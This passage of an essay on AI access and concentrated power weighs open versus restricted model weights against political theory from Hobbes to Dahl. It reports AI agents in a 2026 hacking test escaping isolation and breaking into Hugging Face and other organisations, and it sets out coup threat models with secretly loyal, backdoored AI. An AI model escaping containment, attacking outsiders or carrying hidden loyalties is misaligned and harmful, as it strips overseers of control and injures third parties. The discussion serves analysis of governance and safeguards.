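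Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without taking the weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's own claims, and the copies are likely to be less capable than the original. But the accusation suggests that even hosted access can give rivals more than the developer intended.

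These cases neither confirm nor refute Howard's prediction. None involved criminals or a hostile state stealing a complete frontier model, but a spy who succeeded would try to hide the theft. An older case shows that restrictions can fail and still be useful. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a supplier to a European uranium-enrichment company, took designs for its centrifuges home to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs reached the kind of government that the restriction was meant to exclude, but only a few of them. Those governments needed years to build the centrifuges, whereas someone who steals a model needs only enough computers to run it.

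### Restricted systems that broke into other organisations

In 2026 restricted AI systems harmed outsiders even though nobody had stolen them. That July, AI agents (models that can carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published the same month, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

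These incidents show that a developer can have custody of a model without controlling what it does. OpenAI could decide who used its agents, but it failed to keep them inside the test, and Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. Howard's argument depends on a bad actor, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened because OpenAI was careless. A developer that asks for exclusive custody for safety reasons should therefore have to let outsiders inspect how well it contains its own systems.

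The incidents are much weaker evidence for open release. If the weights had been public, other people could have run the same tests with fewer precautions, or sent agents to attack Hugging Face deliberately. OpenAI could at least stop its own agents, which nobody could have done for every copy of a public model. Hugging Face might have defended itself better with an equally capable model, but we can't tell from what happened in July.

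### AI-enabled coups

A malicious holder would still need a way to rule people who objected. As Ball pointed out, rulers have so far depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials. When Communist hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle to a coup.

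Rose Hadshar explained the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research on risks from AI. Today, someone who wants to launch a coup or run a company as large as Amazon needs many people to cooperate. Even a billionaire cannot turn money into labour at will, because workers have particular skills, refuse some tasks and become harder to coordinate as their numbers grow. Hadshar expects AI workers to have few of these limits. Their owner could make more by paying for more computing power, and train them to do things most people would find abhorrent.

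Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey one person instead of the law. For instance, a president might insist that military AI follow presidential orders, then cancel an election, knowing that it would still obey. AI could already have replaced the government employees who might have resisted.

Another is secret loyalty. In Hadshar's example, the chief executive of an AI company tells its systems to serve him covertly and to build the same loyalty into each later generation. The company then sells its models to the government and the armed forces. Years later, the chief executive could tell the models to take control, or merely to ignore certain orders, without sending in troops.

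Restrictions on access most directly affect the last of the three, exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have a model much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They could use it to plan a coup, or to hack the other side's military machines, disabling some and taking control of others. Their advantage would be especially large if they used the model to improve itself before anyone outside knew how capable it was.

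Hadshar also worries that power could become concentrated without a coup. She imagines an America that still holds elections, but whose parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Most people no longer have jobs, so they vote for whoever offers the most generous benefits, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. People might fail to resist because things changed too fast to understand, or because the powerful had deliberately confused them.

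These forecasts assume that AI will eventually do most human work and that some developers will be well ahead of others. Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond its present level, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, only about the moderate kind that large companies already have. A coup based on exclusive access would be much harder if several rivals kept pace with one another.

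Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies for each of the three dangers. They say developers should train their models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and independent experts should search models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Security should prevent even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Developers should also share their capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access.

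The last proposal supports wider access, but not necessarily open weights, since a legislature, the courts and rival companies could all have the same model under vetted access. Open weights would spread the model further, but they would undermine the first remedy, because anyone with the weights could retrain the model to help with a coup. The developer's own staff may be able to retrain a closed model in the same way, so its refusal to help protects the public only if someone outside the company can check that the refusal is still in place.

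### Objections to Howard

One objection to Howard is that open release also gives a capability to bad actors, including many who could not have built or stolen it. A lone extremist cannot afford to build a frontier model and would probably fail to steal one from OpenAI, but could download a published one. Howard concedes that some people will use open models to hurt others. He would probably reply that most people will use them to create and protect, and that everyone is safer if the world's experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons can work with full models than if only a handful of people at one company can.

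That reply is persuasive when defenders can use the model as quickly as attackers. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them, although the repairs still have to reach every user. The reply is much less persuasive for a pathogen, because an attacker needs to release it only once, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Howard suggests protecting the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA, which he thinks would be a smaller job than restricting all the world's computers. He may be right, but this would also restrict access to a dangerous technology. The protection would have to be in place before the weights were published, and it could fail in some of the same ways, through a dishonest laboratory or a stolen machine.

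Another objection is that a government or developer can vet the people who get access. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, proposed doing this without handing over a model's weights, by hosting the model and giving some users wider permissions than others. For safety research, an outside scientist could submit a program that examines the model and get back only the results. An independent body could also host models from many developers and decide who may use which capabilities.

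Vetting works fairly well for users who don't receive the model's weights, because an approved customer who turns malicious has no copy to keep. It protects less against the developer, whose staff have the weights. Vetting can also fail. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review later found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax had come from.

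Howard would probably reply that vetting only moves the problem to whoever does the vetting. He warns that a board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology on Earth might become the most powerful group in the world. He would add that we can't learn who will control the board in twenty years by checking today's applicants. The board must therefore meet the conditions for any legitimate restriction, but vetting can still be useful. Food and drug regulators also have great power over industries, yet few people would prefer to let anyone sell any medicine.

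Shevlane also objects that spreading a technology does not always spread power. If shops sold modern handcuffs to everyone, he argues, police officers would gain far more than other people, because the law allows the police to arrest people. Similarly, an employee who obtained software for monitoring workers could not simply start using it on her boss. Many AI technologies may mainly strengthen those who already have legal authority, money or large collections of data.

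Shevlane also draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers, which resembles Lazar's between "power to" and "power over". Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it, but no power over how others use it. Publishing the weights therefore largely abolishes the developer's control instead of transferring it to the public. Shevlane thinks the only way to share the developer's power is to bring it under broader governance, for example through regulation of who receives which capabilities.

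Howard would probably reply that a general model is more like an education than a pair of handcuffs. He compares access to AI with Enlightenment proposals to give everyone schooling and the vote, which elites also thought too dangerous. Literacy was useful to governments and to their opponents. The employee cannot monitor her boss, but she could use a good model to find out whether the monitoring is legal, draft a complaint and help her colleagues organise.

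Both are right about some uses. Wide release mainly helps the powerful when a tool works only in combination with legal authority or a large collection of data, as surveillance tools do. It can help the weak more when what people lack is knowledge or skilled advice. Hadshar said she would not worry about concentration if AI made everyone more capable, but she expects the rich to gain much more because they can pay for much more computing power. Publishing the weights would not change that. And the employee could get her legal advice from a hosted model unless, like Gladstein's dissident, she could not risk anyone seeing her questions.

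## Trust in concentrated authority in political theory

Howard worries that a board set up to keep a dangerous technology from bad actors might become the most dangerous body of all. Political philosophers have argued about this problem for centuries. People can harm each other, so they need a government strong enough to stop them, but a government that strong can harm them too. Thomas Hobbes, writing just after the English Civil War, thought the first danger was so much worse that people should put up with almost any ruler. John Locke, writing about thirty years later, thought it would be foolish to accept such a ruler in exchange for protection from each other.

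### Hobbes and private force

Hobbes's case for absolute government in *Leviathan* (1651) starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in their power to kill. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of others.

1. Where no common power restrains people, anyone can kill anyone else.
2. Each person then has to judge alone what their own safety requires.
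3. Nobody can be sure of other people's intentions, and waiting for an attack may be fatal, so it is reasonable to strike first or to gather more power than one wants.
4. Even people who would be content with what they have therefore behave like aggressors, and everyone lives in a state of war (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Only a power strong enough to frighten everyone into keeping the peace can end this war.
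6. That power must have the last word on what peace requires, since otherwise people would go back to settling the question by force.
7. People should therefore give up their private force, and their private judgement about the common safety, to one sovereign (from 4, 5 and 6).

Premise 3 requires only that a few people are aggressors and that nobody can tell who they are. Hobbes did leave people some freedom under the sovereign. They may defend themselves against anyone who comes to kill them, including the sovereign's own officers, and they owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them.

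Hobbes argued that law cannot bind the sovereign. If it did, somebody would have to judge whether the sovereign had broken it, and that judge would be the real sovereign. A law that bound the judge would require another judge, and so on without end. Hobbes concluded that every stable state has someone whom nobody else can overrule, and that trying to divide this power leads toward civil war.

Hobbes allowed that an assembly could be sovereign, even one open to every citizen, but he preferred a king because he thought a king's private interest lies close to the public's. No king, he argued, can be rich or safe if his subjects are poor and weak. Ball's point about soldiers and taxes undermines this argument, since a ruler with machines to fight and work for him could be rich and safe even if his subjects were weak. Hobbes's argument also doesn't help a company that wants to hold a dangerous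 technology by itself. He listed large corporations, a term that then covered towns as well as companies, among the diseases of a state, and compared them to worms in a man's entrails. He would have expected the state to bring such a company under its command.

### Locke's lions

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke ridiculed people who would leave the state of nature for an absolute ruler. He wrote that they take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Later in the book, he argued that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 men is much worse off than someone exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 individual men.

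A commander of 100,000 men has the same total force as 100,000 men acting separately, but he can turn all of it on one victim, while the separate men want different things and get in each other's way. Locke added that nobody can be sure the commander's will is any better than other people's, although his force is 100,000 times greater than any one of theirs.

Hobbes and Locke both assumed that one private person can do only limited damage. Hobbes thought the power to kill one's neighbour was enough to make life without a state unbearable, while Locke compared private violence to the raids of a fox, which a household can guard against or survive. Neither imagined a private person who could kill 100,000 people alone. If private individuals had that power, each would be as dangerous as the absolute ruler, whom Locke compared to a lion, and his argument that people are safer facing many single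 men than one such ruler would no longer hold.

Locke agreed with Hobbes that people should give up private force, so the case for giving it up does not show that Hobbes was right. Locke thought that everyone in the state of nature has an "executive power" to punish wrongdoers, and that a political society exists only where its members have given up this power to the public. He disagreed with Hobbes about the terms of the transfer. For Locke, the legislature holds its power as a trustee, for certain ends, and the people may remove it if it acts against those ends. A technology that lets one person kill thousands is therefore a reason to put it in public custody, but not to free the custodian from control.

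Hobbes would have asked who decides whether the trustee has broken the trust. Locke's answer was that the people do. He argued that this would not lead to constant rebellion, because people put up with much misgovernment and rise only after a long series of abuses. But he accepted that when a ruler and his people disagree about whether the trust has been broken, and no judge on earth has authority over both, they may have to fight. Hobbes was therefore right that limited government can end in civil war. Whether this is a decisive objection to limited government depends on how often it happens and how badly rulers behave when nobody may remove them.

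### Government designed for bad rulers

Revolution is a slow and bloody way to enforce a trust, so later writers looked for institutions that would restrain rulers from day to day. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu observed that people with power tend to push it until they meet a limit, and concluded that power must check power. He divided government into the powers to make laws, to carry them out and to judge disputes. If one body has the first two, it can make tyrannical laws in order to apply them tyrannically. If the judge also makes the laws, he has arbitrary power over people's lives. Montesquieu added that separate bodies are not enough if their members all come from the same class, as in Venice, where nobles filled all three.

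David Hume explained why such precautions make sense even if most rulers are decent. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he accepted political writers' maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who acts only from private interest. He admitted that it is strange for a maxim to be "true in politics" and "false in fact".

Suppose that an independent auditor leaves society 1 unit worse off if the ruler is honest and 100 units better off if he is dishonest. The auditor is worth having if the chance that the ruler is dishonest is more than 1 in 101. Even people who think that 98 per cent of rulers are honest should therefore want the auditor. They should also consider later rulers, because if each has a 2 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of twenty will be is about 33 per cent.

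Hume's own argument relied on the psychology of groups. He thought people are more honest in private life than in politics because concern for their honour restrains them. This restraint weakens when many act together, since each person can count on his own side's approval and soon learns to ignore opponents. A majority also decides for the whole assembly, so if self-interest moves the majority, the minority's honesty makes no difference. If Hume is right, the sincerity of an AI company's employees is poor evidence of how the company will behave.

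He also warned against judging a check by its formal powers. The House of Commons of his day could have taken over the whole government by refusing the king money. He argued that it held back because many members hoped for jobs from the king. Whether a check works therefore depends on what its individual members stand to gain or lose by using its powers.

At OpenAI, a formal check on the chief executive failed because it ran against people's interests. In November 2023 the board of the company's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as the rules allowed. Nearly all the staff, many of whom held a stake in the company's profits, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff may have been right about Altman, but the board could hardly restrain a chief executive if dismissing him would wreck the company.

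*The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, contains the best-known plan for making interests and formal powers work together. Historians usually credit it to James Madison, who regarded elections as the main control on government but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". Madison wanted each branch of government to have the means to resist the others and members with a personal motive to do so. An ambitious senator, for instance, will defend the Senate's powers because they are also his own.

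For this to work, the members of each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Madison made an exception for judges because they need special qualifications, and because they hold office permanently and so soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

Meta's procedure for releasing models does badly by this standard, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to check him.

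Mutual checks also offer a better answer to Hobbes's regress than Locke's appeal to revolution. A court can strike down a law, a legislature can remove a corrupt judge, and voters can replace the legislators. Everyone can be overruled by someone, so there is no need for an endless series of judges. However, the branches can block one another, or one party can gain control of all of them.

Madison considered protecting minorities from an unjust majority by setting up an authority that does not depend on the majority, as hereditary and "self-appointed" governments do. He thought this protection precarious, since such an authority may side with the majority or turn against everyone. A company offers the same kind of protection when it says it will protect the public by keeping a technology to itself and answers to nobody outside. Madison preferred a large republic with so many different interests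 that an unjust majority would be hard to assemble.

Lord Acton went further than Hume, because he thought that most powerful people really were bad. His remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely comes from a letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887) about how historians should judge the popes who ran the Inquisition. Mandell Creighton, a historian and clergyman, had suggested judging popes and kings leniently. Acton replied that any presumption should be against holders of power and should grow with their power. He argued that the law often cannot hold such people responsible while they rule, so historians must do so afterwards.

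Using Acton's presumption against powerful people to judge the dead is open to the objection that the powerful deserve the same fair hearing as anyone else. The presumption is more persuasive as a rule for deciding whether to hand over power. A person who asks for unusual power should have to show that others can control it, even if nobody can show in advance that the person will abuse it. Hume's argument also supports this rule, without relying on Acton's low opinion of great men.

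### Divided authority and an armed people

Defenders of open AI sometimes appeal to this tradition, as Zuckerberg does with his argument about competing interests. But Montesquieu, Hume and *The Federalist 51* recommend dividing authority among offices, which is different from giving every citizen the instruments of government. A judge can free a prisoner but cannot raise an army, and a general who commands an army cannot pay for it without the legislature. Montesquieu did want ordinary people to serve as judges for short periods, as jurors do, but jurors decide together, under the law, and their authority ends with the case.

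The competing interests in Madison's large republic also have to meet in a common legislature. A religious sect or a group of merchants that wants something from the government must persuade others to vote for it, which makes it moderate its demands. A group with a sufficiently powerful technology might not need anyone's vote. Spreading such a technology widely could therefore weaken the restraint Madison relied on.

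Madison's *Federalist No. 46* gives more support to wide distribution. Opponents of the Constitution feared that the new federal government would use an army to crush the states. Madison argued that a country can support an army of at most one hundredth of its population, which in the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 men. That army would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, and Madison doubted that it could ever conquer them. He added that the kings of Europe were afraid to trust their people with arms.

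Readers disagree about what makes this resistance possible. In its 2010 commentary *Federalist No. 46*, the civic education group Constituting America attributes it to the whole population being armed and calls the right to bear arms the ultimate safeguard of freedom. Teaching American History, another educational publisher, presents Madison's *Federalist 46* as an argument that the people can restrain federal officials with the help of their state governments.

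The text fits the second reading better, though it gives some support to the first. In Madison's account, the states appoint the militia's officers, and trusted governments direct it. He wrote that the peoples of Europe might possibly shake off their rulers with arms alone, but he was confident that they would succeed if they also had local governments of their own choosing to organise them.

Hamilton, Madison's ally, worried more than Madison did about armed states. In *Federalist No. 25*, he warned that states with separate military forces would be strongly tempted to challenge the national government. Eleven states did this in 1860 and 1861, when they seceded to preserve slavery. The militia that was supposed to protect the people from oppression had also helped keep enslaved people from rebelling. Distributing force widely protects the people who receive a share of it, but they may use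 it against anyone left out.

The calculation was also optimistic in military terms. George Washington, who had commanded militiamen against the British, told Congress in 1776 that relying on them was like leaning on a broken staff. Comparing numbers of fighters also makes sense only if each citizen's weapon is about as good as a soldier's. This was roughly true of muskets but is much less true of AI, since half a million people, each with a laptop and the same model weights as the government, might together have far less computing power than one government data centre.

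If Madison's argument applies to AI at all, it supports giving strong models to many bodies that citizens control and that can coordinate with one another, such as state governments, cities and public universities. Each would need its own computers and staff who do not answer to the national government. Letting private individuals download the models would also help if a government tried to shut those bodies down, but on Madison's account it would not be enough.

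### The good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill rejected the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good, calling it a "radical and most pernicious misconception". Someone might accept the saying on the grounds that checks and balances guard against rulers who are knaves or may become so, and that a country certain of having a good ruler would not need them.

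Mill first objected that the despot would have to know in detail what every branch of the administration was doing in every district, with only twenty-four hours in a day, or else pick out the few people fit to supervise the rest without supervision themselves. This objection depends on human limits, and an AI that could read every official's files might remove it. But Mill was willing to suppose the difficulty overcome and to imagine a man of "superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of a whole people.

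Mill's main objection to a good despot was the effect on the people. He argued that few will think about public questions if their conclusions can have no effect. They will leave such matters to the government, as they leave the weather to Providence, and care only about their private comforts. Their moral capacities would also shrink, he believed, because people come to care about their country by doing things for it. He therefore thought a good despot could do more lasting harm to an advanced country than a bad one could. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to resist the cruelty of Tiberius.

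Mill then considered a despot who keeps his power in reserve and allows a free press and elected councils. Sooner or later the public will oppose him on some question. If he always gives way, he has become a constitutional king. If he refuses, he must either suppress the opposition or face a struggle he will eventually lose. Under such a despot, the people have their freedom only "on sufferance", like the slave of Pettit's kind master.

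Mill's argument is better support for giving people a say over AI than for giving them access to it. His remedy for passivity is taking part in public decisions, and having a powerful tool is not taking part. A person who asks an excellent model what to think about every public question may be as passive as the subject of a good despot, whether she runs the model on her own computer or uses it through a company's service.

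Mill did not apply his principle to everyone. In *On Liberty* he accepted despotism over peoples he considered barbarous, as long as it improved them. For most of his working life he was an official of the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Mill thought he could tell which peoples were ready for freedom, though he found the same kind of confidence unjustified in supporters of a good despot at home. His example should make readers suspicious of anyone who says the public is not yet ready to control a technology.

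His claims about character are also hard to test. Some people may take little interest in politics under any government and still live well. The political theorist Judith Shklar made a case for limited government that does not depend on citizens developing or improving. "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) starts from cruelty and the fear it creates, an evil that almost everyone wants to avoid.

As Hall explains in *Complacent and Conservative?* (2023), Shklar distinguished her liberalism from Locke's, which she thought assumes sturdy citizens who can stand up for their rights, and from Mill's, which she thought is about personal development. She wanted theorists to think first about the weak and the powerful. In her view, every government has the means to be cruel, and some officials will abuse them, mostly at the expense of the poor and weak. Her remedy was to build suspicion into institutions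 by repeatedly dividing political power, making officials follow known procedures, and letting voluntary associations grow strong enough to resist. According to The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job*, she also defended private property partly because it divides social power.

That last point can support an argument for private possession of AI, since people who own what they need are harder to intimidate. But according to Kaufmann, in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar (1928–1992)*, Shklar held that unequal power makes cruelty possible, and technology can make a private person powerful too. Someone who holds no public office could terrify a city with a pathogen. Shklar concentrated on governments because they have had by far the greatest means of cruelty, and a theory built on fear would have to change its emphasis if that changed.

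Critics on the left, such as Samuel Moyn and Katrina Forrester, complain that Shklar's liberalism aims too low and discourages people from trying to make society more equal. Hall replies that anyone who looks at existing institutions from the position of the weak will find plenty to condemn. He is right that her view is not complacent, but it gives more guidance on preventing a technology's abuse than on sharing its benefits. Patients who die because a medicine came too late, for example, are not victims of cruelty in her sense.

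### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

All of these arguments leave citizens depending on somebody, if only on the judges and auditors who check the ruler. Whether citizens can rely on those people is a separate question from whether they should trust them. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this distinction in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on his habits, so if he had stayed at home one day, they would have been disappointed but would have had no reason to feel betrayed. People who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill towards them and give that person some discretion over something they care about, which makes betrayal possible.

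Baier also proposed a test for whether trust is healthy. Each side should ask whether the relationship would survive if both knew what the other was counting on to keep it going. If an employer is counting on his workers' fear, the workers would stop cooperating if he said so openly. A company that holds a powerful model would also fail the test if it were counting on the public's ignorance of what the model can do.

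Trustworthiness is a quality of the person being trusted. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that societies should help people place trust well rather than simply aim for more trust, because trusting a swindler is a mistake. Placing trust well requires evidence about whether others are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill also noticed that people tell pollsters they distrust various professions and institutions but keep using them. People may likewise say they distrust AI companies while relying heavily on their products, and neither fact shows whether the companies are trustworthy.

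In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin defined trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you to do something if I think you have a reason to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. A shopkeeper who hopes to see a customer again has such a reason. Hardin's account explains much of the confidence people have in AI companies, which need customers. It also implies that people should lose that confidence in a company if its AI made it so powerful that it no longer needed customers, because it would then lack this reason to consider their interests.

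By Hardin's definition of trust, few citizens can trust their government, because they know almost nothing about its officials or what those officials want. He did not consider this a failure, because he argued that liberal institutions rest on distrust. Locke, Hume and Madison designed or defended these institutions for people who cannot count on their rulers' goodwill. Elections, courts and a free press give officials reasons to behave well whether or not anyone trusts them. A government can therefore be trustworthy even though most citizens cannot know that it is.

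Citizens of a liberal state need not be suspicious of everyone in it. A bank's customers can feel relaxed because the vault's designers assumed that somebody might try to rob it. Similarly, people have better reason to trust a company that lets hostile outsiders inspect it than one that asks to be believed.

Even if an auditor checks the company and an inspector checks the auditor, the public must eventually accept someone's word. O'Neill made this point against the hope that adding guarantees could replace trust, and it resembles Hobbes's regress. Mutual checks help here too. A rival company, a newspaper and a court can each expose the others, so a citizen only has to believe that they are not all dishonest together.

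### The costs of distrust

Precautions against knaves can make honest people behave worse. In an experiment, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six day-care centres in Haifa fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently felt some obligation to be on time, until the fine made lateness look like a service they could buy. A regulator that treats every developer as a cheat might similarly lose the help of those who used to report problems voluntarily. The calculation above would then understate the drawbacks of Hume's auditor.

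O'Neill argued that the British government's efforts to make doctors and teachers accountable had led them to pursue whatever was easy to measure, which harmed patients and pupils. Developers who must pass a fixed safety test can likewise train their models to pass it. O'Neill recommended having informed and independent people judge the work as a whole. This gives the judges more discretion, so the public has to trust them more.

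Too many vetoes can also paralyse a state. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to do so, and between 1772 and 1795 they divided the whole country among themselves. Even without formal vetoes, distrust can stop people from acting together in a crisis. *Minogue on Freedom* describes how a national emergency can dissolve a society into people who look after themselves and will not risk organising because others might betray them. Minogue thought that something like this happened in France in 1940.

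Some defenders of limited government accepted wider powers in emergencies. Locke thought that rulers need a "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without the law's permission and sometimes against it. For example, an official may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. But he also observed that good princes had been the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because people let a good prince act outside the law and his successors then claimed the same power as a right. Mill accepted temporary dictatorship in extreme need, but only if the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom.

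The Roman Republic made temporary rule by one man an institution. When a crisis, usually a war, called for a single commander, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator, who held office for six months at most. According to Livy, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated the enemy and resigned on the sixteenth day. Machiavelli admired the system, arguing that republics act too slowly in a crisis because several people have to agree, and that a republic without a lawful way to act quickly will have to break its own laws. In his view, the dictatorship was safe because it was short and because the dictator could not abolish the Senate or change the constitution.

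Later emergency powers have often lacked these limits. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | What it permits | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship until 202 BC | A consul names someone else, usually at the Senate's request | Command for a particular task | After six months at most |
| Sulla's dictatorship, 82 BC | An assembly, after his army had taken Rome | Making laws and remaking the constitution | When Sulla chooses |
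| Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution | The president, with a minister's signature | Emergency decrees, including the suspension of some basic rights | Parliament can demand it, but the president can dissolve parliament |
| South Africa's 1996 constitution | The president, under an act of parliament, and the courts can review the decision | Limits on some rights, but not on others such as the right to life | After 21 days unless parliament extends it, with a 60 per cent vote for second and later extensions |

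In Rome, the person who declared an emergency could not be the one who gained power from it. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution did not include this safeguard. When parliament voted in July 1930 to revoke the government's decrees, President Hindenburg dissolved parliament. The decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 remained in force until the end of Nazi rule.

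The same safeguard matters for technology. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI might sometimes have to put resilience before empowerment, but he did not propose that anyone else should decide when such a period begins and ends. A legislature or a court could make that decision. It could let a company withhold a dangerous model immediately, but have the restriction expire unless the legislature or court renewed it.

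Even a strict time limit works only if somebody can enforce it. Sulla's soldiers were more loyal to him than to the Senate, so no law could have removed him. Julius Caesar, who had defeated his rivals in a civil war, became dictator for life in 44 BC. The danger is greater when emergency power includes exclusive use of a technology that is improving quickly. A six-month ban on all use of a new model can expire, but if one agency or company is exempt, it may be so far ahead by the end that the others can no longer make it share.

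## Rule by experts and the control of nuclear weapons

An agency or company with a long lead in a dangerous technology might argue that it should stay in charge because it understands the technology better than anyone else. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of rule guardianship, in which a minority governs because it supposedly knows better than the public what is good and how to achieve it. Nuclear weapons are a good test of the idea, since democracies have left control of them to a few people for eighty years.

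### Plato's pilot

In the *Republic* (in *The Complete Plato*), Plato compares a city to a ship. The captain, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but he is slightly deaf, sees badly and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none has learned how. The true pilot studies the seasons, the stars and the winds, but the sailors call him a useless stargazer.

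Plato thought rulers needed more than intelligence. His guardians would own no private property, and before ruling at fifty they would study mathematics for ten years and hold junior offices for fifteen. Modern advocates of guardianship require less of the experts and emphasise the danger of the technology.

1. Decisions about some technologies depend on technical knowledge that few people have.
2. A mistake in these decisions could kill millions of people.
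3. Most citizens know little about the subject and have little reason to learn, because one vote almost never changes a result.
4. When a mistake could be catastrophic, the people most likely to avoid it should decide.
5. Experts are the people most likely to avoid it (from 1 and 3).
6. A few experts should therefore control such technologies on everybody's behalf (from 2, 4 and 5).

Good evidence supports premise 3. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* cites a 2004 poll in which most Americans estimated that their country had 200 nuclear weapons. The magazine later put the true number at 7,700. But governments have kept much of the relevant information secret, so the public's ignorance is partly a result of guardianship and therefore a poor argument for it.

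Premise 5 is more doubtful. A pilot can know how to reach a port without knowing which port the passengers should want to visit, or how bad a storm they should risk to arrive a day earlier.

### Dahl's reply

Dahl made the same objection in detail in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He also gave a lecture in Chile based on the book, and a journal there published the lecture as *Las armas nucleares* (1985). He argued that true guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which he meant the ability and the will to pursue the public good.

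Nuclear policy raises moral questions that technical knowledge can't settle. One is whether the United States should fire back if Soviet missiles were already on their way, and what that would achieve apart from revenge. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops condemned retaliation against enemy cities even after an attack on American ones. Other questions are whether a country should threaten to do something that it would be wrong to do, and at what point surrender would be better than continuing a war. Dahl saw no reason to think that the officials who made nuclear policy were especially good at answering such questions, and he suspected that their specialised work might even dull their moral sense.

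Dahl also thought the officials' technical knowledge was less useful than it seemed, because an expert knows one field well and a sensible policy draws on many. He suggested that anyone who claims to have a general science of government should write policies in a dozen fields and let experts in each field judge them.

Experts also rely on untested assumptions about how the world works. American planners put several warheads on each missile, each with its own target. Critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, which it did, and the Pentagon later proposed that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the command centre meant to warn of an attack on North America had no reliable emergency power supply.

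Such stories show that experts make mistakes, but not that other people would make fewer. Most citizens would do worse than an engineer at designing a lock that prevents an accidental launch. Dahl has a better argument, which is that experts lose their advantage when a decision involves risk. Suppose that one strategy carries a 10 per cent chance of a war that would kill everyone in the country, and another carries a 30 per cent chance of a war that would kill a quarter of them. Expected deaths are 10 per cent of the population under the first and 7.5 per cent under the second. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths, or to make sure that the country survives, should choose the second strategy, while someone who wants above all to avoid nuclear war should choose the first. Experts can help to estimate the probabilities, though in reality they could only guess, but their training does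 not teach them which aim matters most.

People are inconsistent about risk. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the first programme. When the experimenters describe the same programmes in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, most people prefer the second. Sophisticated participants changed their minds as often as naive ones.

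A supporter of guardianship could answer that today's officials are not true guardians and that a country should train better ones. Dahl replied that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify and train guardians, or to remove those who turn out badly. Many authoritarian rulers of the twentieth century had claimed to be guardians of the common good. Their subordinates told them what they wanted to hear, so these rulers often made terrible mistakes.

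In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko objects that governing requires virtues and skills that some people inevitably develop more than others, and questions whether universal suffrage is morally valid. But Dahl can accept that some people would govern better. His argument requires only that no procedure can reliably find them and keep them honest once nobody can dismiss them.

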